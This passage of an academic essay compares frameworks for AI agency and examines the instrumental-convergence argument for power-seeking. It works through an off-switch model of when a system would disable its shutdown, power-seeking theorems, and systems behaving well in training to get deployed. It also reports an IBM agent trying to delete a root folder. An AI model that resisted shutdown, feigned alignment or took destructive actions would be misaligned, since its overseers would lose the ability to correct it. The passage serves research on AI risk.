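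Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each of their five levels is a role for the user, and they illustrate all five with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. As an operator, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
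2. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, splits the tasks with it and can take over its work at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user comments on the plan and the findings, while the agent does the work.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, and that is all.

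The model, the tools and the environment are the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise with capability. They propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy for a given model, set of tools and environment. Developers would have to renew a certificate after changing any of these.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents on five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses a tool and what to do with it, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

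These two scales can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders, because Feng and colleagues' scale measures oversight and Mitchell and colleagues' scale is largely about affordances. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs constantly in the background, unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool. It is high on the first scale but only at the middle level of the second, because all it does is call a tool. A coding agent that asks permission before every command is low on the first scale, but it reaches the top level of the second if it can write and run any code once the user agrees.

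This affects how to read Mitchell and colleagues' main argument, that risks to people rise as users give up control. They judged how each of 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety, fares at higher levels. Privacy, safety and security get worse, they argue, because a system with more freedom can do more things that nobody foresaw. But for seven of the values, they trace risks to the underlying model, and those risks are present at every level. For some values, including efficiency and assistance to users, the benefits also grow. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they recommend that developers stop short of it.

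The general claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is reasoning from product descriptions and earlier research, not a count of how often agents at each level did harm. Because their levels raise affordances and lower human control together, we can't tell from the argument how much of the risk comes from each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also regard full autonomy as undesirable, but they make an exception for a system that is well aligned, has limited capabilities and can't affect anything outside a contained environment. Feng and colleagues likewise think an observer-level agent may be justified in a closed environment. The claim seems better supported with such exceptions, because it is hard to see what a fully autonomous agent in a sealed simulation would endanger.

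Oversight can also be a formality. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money by itself with one that needs a user to click "approve" first. The two agents are at different levels of autonomy, but their risks are similar if the user approves everything.

Feng and colleagues' proposed test has a related problem. It measures how much help an agent needs, which depends partly on capability, whereas the definition concerns how developers designed the agent. The tester first runs the agent alone, then adds increasing human help until it succeeds at its tasks, and the least help that suffices determines its level. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone would fail alone and get a low level, even if its developers let it run unsupervised.

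A third scale, Mirsky's, includes self-knowledge. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses its six levels, numbered 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself, and one at level 3 can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. The study's agents sent email, ran commands and managed files, but appeared to be at level 2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. An agent that learned to do so would rank higher on Mirsky's scale but might well rank lower on Feng and colleagues' scale, since it would involve its user more.

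### What the lists leave out

Of the six lists, only Ngo's has separate items for situational awareness, scope of goals, and coherence. Dung's minimal goal-directedness covers part of coherence, since it requires a system to aim for the same states in many different situations.

The omission is common beyond these six. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review by Raji and Bashir of 21 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, lists the attributes found in them. Goal complexity appears in sixteen of the papers and autonomy in fifteen. Situational awareness and scope of goals are not on its list. Temporal coherence, meaning memory, appears only in Bent's paper.

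One reason is that governance researchers generally assume that people set an agent's goals. Shavit and colleagues explicitly describe their agents as pursuing goals that humans define, in environments that humans determine. On that assumption, the user's request sets the scope of the goal, so scope doesn't need a separate score. Alignment researchers worry about the case where training has given the system some other goal. Then it matters a great deal how much of the world that goal concerns, how consistently the system pursues it, and whether the system knows that people can retrain it.

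Governance researchers also need attributes that a regulator or a company can check. Either can read a list of an agent's permissions, and a user can see whether the agent asks before it acts. It is harder to check what a model knows about its own situation, because that requires running experiments or examining the network's internals, and the results may be ambiguous.

This explanation doesn't fully account for Dung's list, which has no item for situational awareness or scope even though Dung discusses the possibility that AI could disempower humanity. Dung may have left them out because the list's five dimensions come from existing theories of agency, in which the typical agent is a person or an animal. Such theories have little reason to cover whether an agent knows that it is software being tested.

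The other side has exceptions too. Lassiter and Bent describe a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, meant for governance, that grades systems on five attributes: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The purpose score depends partly on whether a system keeps its goal when someone tries to redirect it, which is close to what Ngo calls coherence. Chiappetta and Mahari drew on American case law about intent, where courts have long had to decide whether a defendant pursued a goal or drifted into an act.

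*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) lists self-awareness as one of its seven dimensions and divides it into modelling one's own capabilities, reflecting on internal states and defending one's identity. Researchers want to find out whether a system that knows what it is will also defend itself, but they can't use this self-awareness score to do so because it already includes self-defence.

These omissions could affect regulation. Two coding agents could have the same tools, skill and supervision, but one might be finished with a project when the tests pass, while the other has come to favour the project's survival over the coming years. Both could easily have identical levels under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, and a regulator who relied on those levels would then apply the same rules to both. The two agents would differ on the attribute Ngo calls scale.

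Ngo's list, by contrast, has no item for affordances or autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's two financial advisers, one that recommends trades and one that executes them, could therefore score the same on all six of its traits. The omission makes some sense because Ngo was asking what kind of mind would try to gain more power, not how much power it starts with. Neither list includes the content of a system's goals, though Ngo notes separately that a highly agentic AI whose goal is to remain subordinate to people might never seek influence.

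### Scoring the five systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels fit the five example systems reasonably well, though some of the ratings are judgement calls. For autonomy, a level 1 system does a single task and people directly oversee everything else. A level 3 system does most tasks but needs human input for critical decisions, and a level 4 system does everything by itself in certain circumstances. Goal complexity runs from one goal that the system pursues directly (level 1), through one goal that takes a longer sequence of actions (level 2), to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order (level 4). Generality runs from a single speciality (level 1), through several different domains (level 3), to most kinds of human cognitive work (level 4).

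| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satnav | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Chess engine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pretrained language model | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Recommender system | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding agent of 2026 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The chess engine's scores are the ones Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, and they apply to an engine that plays whole games by itself. The recommender gets a 4 for autonomy because nobody approves its choices, and a 3 for efficacy because it acts only through people but influences a great many of them. The language model's 1 for goal complexity could be a 0. Dung thinks the best way to predict such a model is to treat it as having the goal of predicting text accurately, but one could also say it has no goal.

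The coding agent's efficacy is the hardest to score because none of the three kinds of environment really fits. A company's live database is neither a simulation nor a physical object, and the agent may be able to delete it with no person in between. With intermediate influence, the agent scores a 3 if the environment counts as mediated and a 4 if it counts as physical. The 4 seems more accurate because the damage could be permanent.

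Ngo sets no levels, so the next table uses 0 for none, 1 for slight, 2 for moderate and 3 for high.

| System | Self-awareness | Planning | Consequentialism | Scale | Coherence | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satnav | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Chess engine | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Pretrained language model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommender system | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
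| Coding agent of 2026 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ngo considers a satnav consequentialist to a limited extent, since it reroutes drivers around congestion, and thinks it may have some of the other traits slightly. The satnav's 3 for coherence departs from Ngo's view because the satnav, like the chess engine and the recommender, applies one scoring rule to every choice and could hardly be more unified. The coding agent gets only a 2 for consequentialism because it also follows instructions and rules regardless of the outcome, as people often do.

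The row of zeros follows Ngo's suggestion that a language model could become very good at answering questions without any of the six traits. The zero for self-awareness is the most doubtful, because a large model is trained on a lot of text about language models. Still, nothing in pretraining requires it to treat its output as something that affects the world.

The coding agent scores at least as high as the other four systems on every dimension of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, so it ranks as the most agentic of the five. On Ngo's traits it ranks above only the language model, because the three simpler systems are more coherent. Coherence is automatic for a system with one fixed rule and a tiny world, but harder for a system that has to reconcile a user's request, a developer's rules and its own half-finished plan. A high coherence score is no cause for alarm unless the system also scores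 high on other traits.

The language model comes last on all of Ngo's traits. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, it can't be ranked against the satnav, the chess engine or the recommender, because it is more general than all three but lower than each on at least one other dimension. If generality were treated as separate from agency, the model would rank below the satnav and the recommender. It still couldn't be ranked against the chess engine, which is higher on autonomy and goal complexity but lower on efficacy.

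The recommender's ranking changes the most between the two lists. On Ngo's traits it is below both the chess engine and the satnav. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels it is well above both for autonomy and efficacy, and only its low goal complexity keeps it from outranking them. If its developers trained it to lengthen a whole evening's viewing and not just to win the next click, its goal complexity might rise to 2, which would put it above both systems on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels. Its planning score on Ngo's list might rise to 1, but it would still be below both there.

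The first ranking is more useful for deciding what to regulate this year, because the recommender reaches millions of people and no one checks its choices, even though it hardly plans. The chess engine plans very well but can only move pieces. Its search is more interesting than the recommender to someone wondering what a more powerful successor might do if it could act more widely.

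## Which attributes does the argument about power-seeking need?

The best-known argument that advanced AI could be dangerous starts from the observation that some things help with almost any goal. A machine can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if people have switched it off, so a machine with either goal has a reason to stay on. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012. Bostrom's thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals (the things it wants for their own sake), so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those instrumental goals. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025) suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power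 by default?* that many if not all of these are forms of power.

The argument depends on several separate attributes, and a system can lack any of them. Agency alone is not enough, even though the thesis is supposed to apply when nobody knows what an agent's final goals are.

### Three conditions for seeking power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, restricts the argument to systems with three properties:

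- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power today, such as hacking, scientific research, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. The system could say what would happen if it tried to stop people turning it off about as well as a person could, and it uses this knowledge when it plans.

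AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in this sense unless it chooses its output to promote some objective. The definitions don't require long-term objectives or the maximisation of expected utility, and a system that can only answer questions may meet them.

Carlsmith then argues that we should expect a system to seek power by default if it plans in pursuit of an objective that its designers didn't intend, power would promote that objective, and the system's model lets it recognise this. Carlsmith also says this step is one of the places where the report's abstractions are most likely to mislead, because a system might plan only in some looser sense that doesn't support the prediction.

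Unintended behaviour isn't always power-seeking. One of Carlsmith's examples is an AI that is meant to send electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, sends it to only one. This could do serious harm. But the AI isn't trying to hack into more computers to improve its calculations, or to stop people from taking it off the grid, so its operators can notice the fault and fix it.

The table below breaks the argument into steps and gives the attribute that each one uses.

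| Step | What it uses |
|---|---|
| The system favours some outcomes over others | goal-directedness |
| Those outcomes reach far enough for power to help | scope of goals |
| The system compares courses of action by where they lead, including indirect ones | planning |
| It knows that people can switch it off or retrain it, and what would follow | situational awareness |
| It keeps the same goals long enough to benefit | coherence |
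| It can get power at an acceptable cost | capability, affordances, autonomy |
| Nothing else it cares about outweighs the gain | content of its goals |

The second step is Ngo's addition. Ngo thinks instrumental convergence leads to dangerous behaviour only in agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power. Carlsmith's version implies this in its clause about power promoting the objective. The table omits generality because a system could be dangerous with only a few skills, if they were the right ones. The last row isn't an attribute of agency.

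### A system with an off switch

Suppose a system gains one unit a day of whatever it values, and its operators plan to switch it off at the end of today. It can disable the switch and keep running, but it would lose 3 units by doing so.

If the system complies, it gets 1 unit. If it resists, and its goal covers *T* days including today, it gets *T* − 3 units. Resisting gets it more only if *T* is greater than 4. A system whose goal covers five days would get 2 units by resisting, and one whose goal covers thirty days would get 27.

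A system might instead care about all future days, but less about each one than about the day before. Let a unit tomorrow be worth γ units today, a unit the day after γ², and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. An endless run of days is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The system does better by resisting if 1/(1 − γ) − 3 is more than 1, that is, if γ is above 0.75.

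Now start from a system that would resist, and remove one attribute at a time:

- Its goals end today. *T* is 1, so resisting would get it −2 units and complying gets it 1.
- None of its plans include the switch. It compares ways of doing today's work and nothing else. It may want to earn units for a century, but it never works out that resisting would help.
- It doesn't know that the switch affects it. It may know that there is a switch, but in its model the units keep arriving whether or not anyone uses it. Complying looks worth *T* and resisting looks worth *T* − 3.

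Any one of these removals is enough to stop the system from resisting, however much it has of the other attributes. 

The remaining attributes change the calculation more gradually. If an attempt to disable the switch succeeds with probability *p*, and the system loses the 3 units either way, resisting is worthwhile when *p* × (*T* − 1) is more than 3. With a horizon of thirty days, a success rate of about 10 percent is enough. Coherence works like the discount factor. If there is a 30 percent chance each night that the system stops valuing the units, and it counts only the units it will still value when they arrive, tomorrow's unit is worth 0.7 to it today, which is below the threshold of 0.75, so it complies.

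Such a system might try to stop its goals from changing, which is another item on Bostrom's list. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, there is less reason to expect an AI to resist retraining than to resist shutdown.

The thresholds also depend on each other. If the system loses *c* units by disabling the switch, it gains overall from resisting when *T* is more than 1 + *c*, or when γ is above *c*/(1 + *c*). A more capable system might lose only half a unit, and then a horizon of two days would be enough to make resisting worthwhile. So no fixed horizon is short enough to be safe, as Carlsmith also notes. Similarly, most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but Carlsmith points out that most would cross the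 street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

The discussion so far concerns resistance that a system works out for itself, but a system could also acquire the habit of resisting in training. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. Although it rewarded them only for staying hidden or finding the other team, they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much planning this involved. If a system received more reward in training whenever it avoided interruption, it might learn to avoid interruption without working out why this helps, and removing its ability to plan would then not remove the habit.

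### Why "it maximises a utility function" doesn't help

That an advanced AI will maximise a utility function does not imply that it will resist shutdown, though people sometimes draw that conclusion. A brick maximises some utility function, and so does a system that lets its operators switch it off.

The prediction in the example came from a kind of utility function that counts units earned on later days, and the system can earn those units only while it is running.

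### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows an optimal policy, which is one that no other policy beats in discounted reward. The power of a state is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could collect after reaching it, averaged over many possible reward functions.

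In one example, an agent can shut down, which leaves it in a single state permanently, or enter a room with two states and settle in either. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state in the room has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" is counted over the ways to shuffle rewards among states. In a simplified version, an agent cares only about where it ends up, and it can end up in three places, one of which is shutdown. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these places. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, staying on would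 be optimal in 99 percent of the assignments.

An optimal policy takes full account of the environment, including what happens after shutdown. In effect, the theorem assumes perfect planning and perfect knowledge of the agent's situation, and only the goals vary. The discount factor determines the agent's scope. At a discount factor of 0, an agent considers only the next state, so if all states draw their rewards from the same distribution, it is as likely to enter a room with few options as one with many. The tendency to keep options open thus depends on caring about the future, as in the example of the off switch.

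Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They left trained systems for later work. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine what agents with randomly selected desires would do. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's desires. Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but doesn't think this amounts to a general tendency to seek power. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because collecting them would delay the delivery. Disempowering people could also close off options, since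 it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the prior question of what it means for something to "promote" a goal. The question does not arise in the off-switch example, which stipulates that more expected units are better, but the general thesis depends on an answer.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis than Gallow and proves a version of it without assuming rewards at every step. The agents maximise expected utility over final outcomes, and their utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Tarsney treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. A destroyed agent can bring about only one. If the agent could also bring about that distribution by surviving and doing nothing, then surviving keeps that option and usually adds others.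 An agent with random utilities is therefore more likely to choose survival in such cases.

A system often has to give something up to survive. In the off-switch example, a system that disables the switch gives up 3 units, so it can no longer reach the outcome in which it keeps them. Each choice rules out an outcome that the other allows, so this result doesn't apply.

A better measure of power can't cover every case either. Tarsney proves that no measure can rank all pairs of options so that random agents always tend to choose the one with more power. The proof compares two kinds of power. With ten possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any single outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, for which nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is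 worth 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and at most 0.92 from the other option. An agent that is hard to please, for which one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, gets 0.11 from ruling out a worthless outcome and 0.25 from making the good one more likely. So we need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which option it will choose.

An important exception is an agent that could gain the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That power would give it nearly everything it could want, whatever its goals. Tarsney concludes that most such agents would be tempted to seek it unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for that much control, instrumental convergence may predict relatively little. So how much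 the theorem predicts depends heavily on an agent's capabilities and affordances, which are missing from the informal slogan that power helps with any goal.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue it. The third and strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the first two.

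Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare matter too. In the off-switch example, such values add a loss to resisting. If the system counts defying its operators as a loss of 50 units, resisting is worthwhile only when *T* is more than 54. That loss would deter a system that cares only about the next month, but not one that cares equally about every day of the next century. Thorstad calls a related problem "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so much that a feasible amount of success would outweigh the harm of disempowering people. A system's scruples therefore need to be stronger when its other goals are broader in scope.

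Thorstad also objects to the counting behind Turner and colleagues' theorem. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large cluster of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something private, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this gives developers an easy way to make AI safe, or a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as much the same and treat Dreamland like shutdown. The second answer is more plausible, but it means that the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

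The number of possible goals also doesn't show how likely each one is. Suppose someone assigns 1 to helping an old lady cross the street and −100 to robbing her. Those two numbers can be assigned in only two ways, but it doesn't follow that this person had an even chance of growing up to prefer robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more bad assignments without making any of them more likely. This seems to me a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the narrower conclusion that an agent whose goals favour staying on will have a reason to resist shutdown. Tarsney also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

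So it matters which goals training produces, and Thorstad's evidence on this is weaker. Thorstad told the model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. But Carlsmith had already noted that a capable system will probably understand what people want whether or not it shares their goals, so an answer in a chat is mainly evidence of understanding. Experiments that make a model act when its goal conflicts with being shut down are more relevant.

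Thorstad also observes that many known examples of training going wrong involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. That is a good reason not to extrapolate directly from these examples to advanced AI. But it is not much reassurance, because such an agent lacked the awareness and affordances to seek power over people, whatever its goals were.

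### How far does a modest goal reach?

In response to the essay, a reader raised a difficulty with Ngo's condition that goals must be large in scale. Bostrom had imagined an AI that turns the Solar System into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Its goal is to answer a single question, but more computing power would help, so even a modest goal seems to give an AI a reason to seek a great deal of power.

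Ngo replied that this skips over what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward a system for solving maths problems, and during training it can only think. It might acquire the goal of solving maths problems by any means, or of solving them by thinking. Both goals would earn the same reward in training, but only the first would give it a reason to take over the Solar System.

Human goals often come with an implied context. If putting a cup on a table required bringing about world peace first, Ngo would give up on the cup, because the goal only covered this cup, this table and the usual ways of moving one to the other, not because of any safe values. Similarly, someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make sure that at least one arrives, but most people think "get a coffee", not "maximise the probability that I have coffee". Ngo conceded that "large-scale" may be a bad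 term for this, since the property depends on how the agent thinks about its goal as well as on the goal itself.

Another reader thought the difference was in agency. On this view, a system that seizes the galaxy to prove a theorem has the same goal as one that just thinks, but considers a wider range of plans.

We can tell these two explanations apart by pointing out to the system a drastic means it hasn't used. This should change what the system does if its planning simply never got that far, but not if its goal excludes the means. The distinction matters for safety because a limit on planning may disappear as the system becomes more capable, or as soon as a user suggests a means its planning hadn't reached.

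The coffee example also shows that short-term goals are less of a safeguard than the earlier calculation suggested. That calculation assumed that the operators would switch the system off after today, when a goal that ended today no longer had anything at stake. Suppose instead that a system values finishing a task by this evening at 1 unit, and that there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it would otherwise succeed, disabling the switch gains it 0.05 units on average. That isn't enough to justify losing 3 units to disable the switch, but if the system would lose almost nothing, it has a reason to disable it even though its goal ends this evening.

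Ngo is unsure which kind of goal training will produce. It might produce goals with an implied context, because common sense is useful and a system that learns to follow human instructions has to learn what people mean by them. But people evolved in small groups and some now want to influence the whole world for centuries, so goals can grow far beyond the setting that produced them. Developers also have commercial reasons to encourage goals with a larger scope. Ngo and Carlsmith both expect demand for AI that can pursue long-term objectives, such as running a company. The worry about scope therefore seems more serious for an AI that runs a business than for one that fixes a bug, even if both use the same model.

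### The content of the goals

The content of a system's goals, the last row of the table, can determine whether it seeks power, whatever its agency profile. Ngo's example of an AI whose goal is to remain subordinate to people could plan decades ahead and understand its situation perfectly, and still let its operators switch it off.

The exact goal matters a lot here. "Do what my operators ask" is about the system's own conduct, whereas "Make sure that people stay in control for the next hundred years" is about a large-scale outcome. A system with the second goal might refuse to be switched off because it expected to be needed later to protect people from some other AI.

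Training could in principle produce an aversion to seeking power. Carlsmith expects developers to select strongly against any power-seeking they observe, and thinks it would be great news if this worked reliably. But he calls this "a delicate dance", because the system would have to plan toward its objectives using a model of the world that shows how power would help, and consistently ignore that fact.

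It would also be hard to know whether the training had worked. A system with enough planning, scope and situational awareness has a reason to behave well during training whatever its goals are, because good behaviour gets it deployed, and deployment may bring it more power. So its good behaviour is weak evidence about its goals. The same behaviour is better evidence when a system lacks one of these attributes, because it has less reason or less ability to pretend.

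## Which attributes do other harms depend on?

Seeking power is only one way an AI system could do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control, which includes power-seeking, under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. The other harms depend on different attributes, and some require hardly any agency.

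### Misuse

Someone who wants to commit a crime with AI needs a system that is good at something dangerous, but the system doesn't need goals. A program could help someone design a toxin by predicting how changes will affect a protein, even though it makes no plans and takes no actions. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi's (2026) summary of the official report, gives the report's estimate that 23 percent of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. That figure doesn't measure how often anyone has misused them.

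A catastrophe might not require the system to have agency either. Carlsmith's argument requires an AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, but people can supply the last two. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, had no strategy of its own. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the attack over years. An intelligence agency could do the same with a system that is far better than any person at hacking and propaganda but does nothing without instructions. The agency's officers would decide which governments to infiltrate, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. If they gained permanent control over everyone else, the result would be about as bad for those people as a takeover by an AI.

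People who make this argument often add that such a catastrophe could come sooner than an AI takeover, because AI systems may become highly capable before they become agentic. This point is weaker now that developers build their most capable models into agents that plan and use tools.

One could object that the officers and their software together are an agent, so the catastrophe does need agency. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can have agency that its parts lack. They require such a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The officers could supply whatever the software lacks, so the combination probably qualifies.

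But it still matters whether the person or the AI does the planning, because that affects how others can stop them. People who plan a crime have to recruit, pay and talk to each other. Police can arrest them, a company can cut off their access to its model, and an accomplice can refuse or go to a newspaper. If the AI does the planning, arresting its user may not be enough, and its developers face the unsolved technical problem of controlling what it aims for. A person can also direct only so many systems at once, but that limit largely disappears when the systems direct themselves.

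*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or let the government fall. A ruler with autonomous AI police would need far fewer of them. So although people can misuse AI that has no agency, agency can remove some of the best protections against misuse.

### Accidents

Accidents don't require bad intentions from anyone. In *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), developers at IBM described the agents they were building. A cybersecurity team noticed one of these agents, made for IT work, "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a computer.

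An accident of this kind happens only if the agent is able to take the damaging action and nobody stops it in time. The same model would do no damage if it lacked permission to delete files, or if it needed approval from a person who read the request properly. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what a user wants. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the official report also predicts that autonomy will make it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

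Harm also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. None of the six lists of attributes has a separate item for this, though it could count as a feature of affordances. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises Anthropic's study of its own products, in which 80 percent of tool calls had some safeguard and 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a million tool calls would include 8,000 irreversible ones.

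More autonomy doesn't always mean more failures. Between August and December 2025, the success rate of Anthropic's coding agent on the hardest tasks doubled in internal use, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because there was less to correct or because they were paying less attention. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations, and if people were paying less attention, they could miss a rare but serious failure.

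### What developers notice

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. All had worked on reducing the risks of an agent that people outside the team would use. Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire about the product and rated how relevant various risks were to it. In the interview, they ranked five of the relevant risks. They also drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with the risk in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the team's safeguards against each.

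The study links one main risk to each of four attributes. The table shows how many developers raised each risk and how many described limiting the attribute as a safeguard.

| Attribute | Risk | Raised the risk | Limited the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent breaks rules that its developers set | 8 | 7 |
| Environment complexity | Attacks on connected tools and data, or damage to them | 10 | 8 |
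| Goal complexity | Inaccurate results | 19 | 5 |
| Adaptability | Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 | 15 |

Goal complexity leads to inaccuracy partly because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task about 67 percent of the time and a 50-step task about 36 percent. Adaptability makes faults harder to reproduce, and therefore harder to fix. When one team replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, the agent could handle more requests but was less likely to do the same thing twice.

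Most of the safeguards made the product less agentic. Developers required approval for risky actions, gave the agent fewer or narrower tools, assigned it easier problems, or replaced its choices with a fixed workflow. These safeguards also made the product less useful, because its usefulness depended on the attributes they limited. Other safeguards used a second model to check the first, and 17 developers worried that such safeguards were unreliable.

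Interviews are good evidence of what developers notice and what they do about it, and they can suggest how an attribute leads to a failure. They can't show how often an agent fails, or whether it would have failed less with more supervision and the same tools, because nobody varied one attribute and held the others fixed. The four headings come from earlier research on agents, so the study isn't independent evidence that these are the right four. The developers also all worked for one company, and people who have already dealt with an agent's risks are probably more alert to them than most.

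The developers' silence about a harm also isn't evidence that it is unlikely. They paid most attention to risks that could make their product fail. They didn't treat job losses as a central concern, although these were among the public's main worries in a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries.

### Compulsive use

A recommender system can contribute to compulsive viewing by doing what its developers trained it to do, without making a mistake or breaking a rule. Crook uses this case to test the four conditions for blaming a harm on a system's agency profile.

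Many users say they spend more time on such platforms than they would like. This is fairly direct evidence that they act against their own longer-term goals, as the conditions require. Crook also cites a correlation between excessive use and poor mental health, but this is weaker evidence because unhappy people may watch more.

The system must also behave as if it were maximising something that depends on a person acting against those goals. Crook calls such a system adversarial towards that person, whether or not anybody intended it. The platforms earn advertising money from users' attention, though they often keep their exact training objectives secret. But viewing time also includes time that users are glad to have spent. If someone wants to watch for half an hour but watches for an hour and a half, the system's score depends on the extra hour, so the condition holds for this user. The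 same recommender can therefore be adversarial towards this user but not towards someone who stops after the half hour they had planned.

Next, the harm has to depend on the system's agential properties. Besides the study of video sites, Crook cites a study of users of the Chinese app WeChat, which found that personalisation increased people's attachment to social media and so led to addictive behaviour. This suggests that adapting to each user matters, but it provides little evidence about planning.

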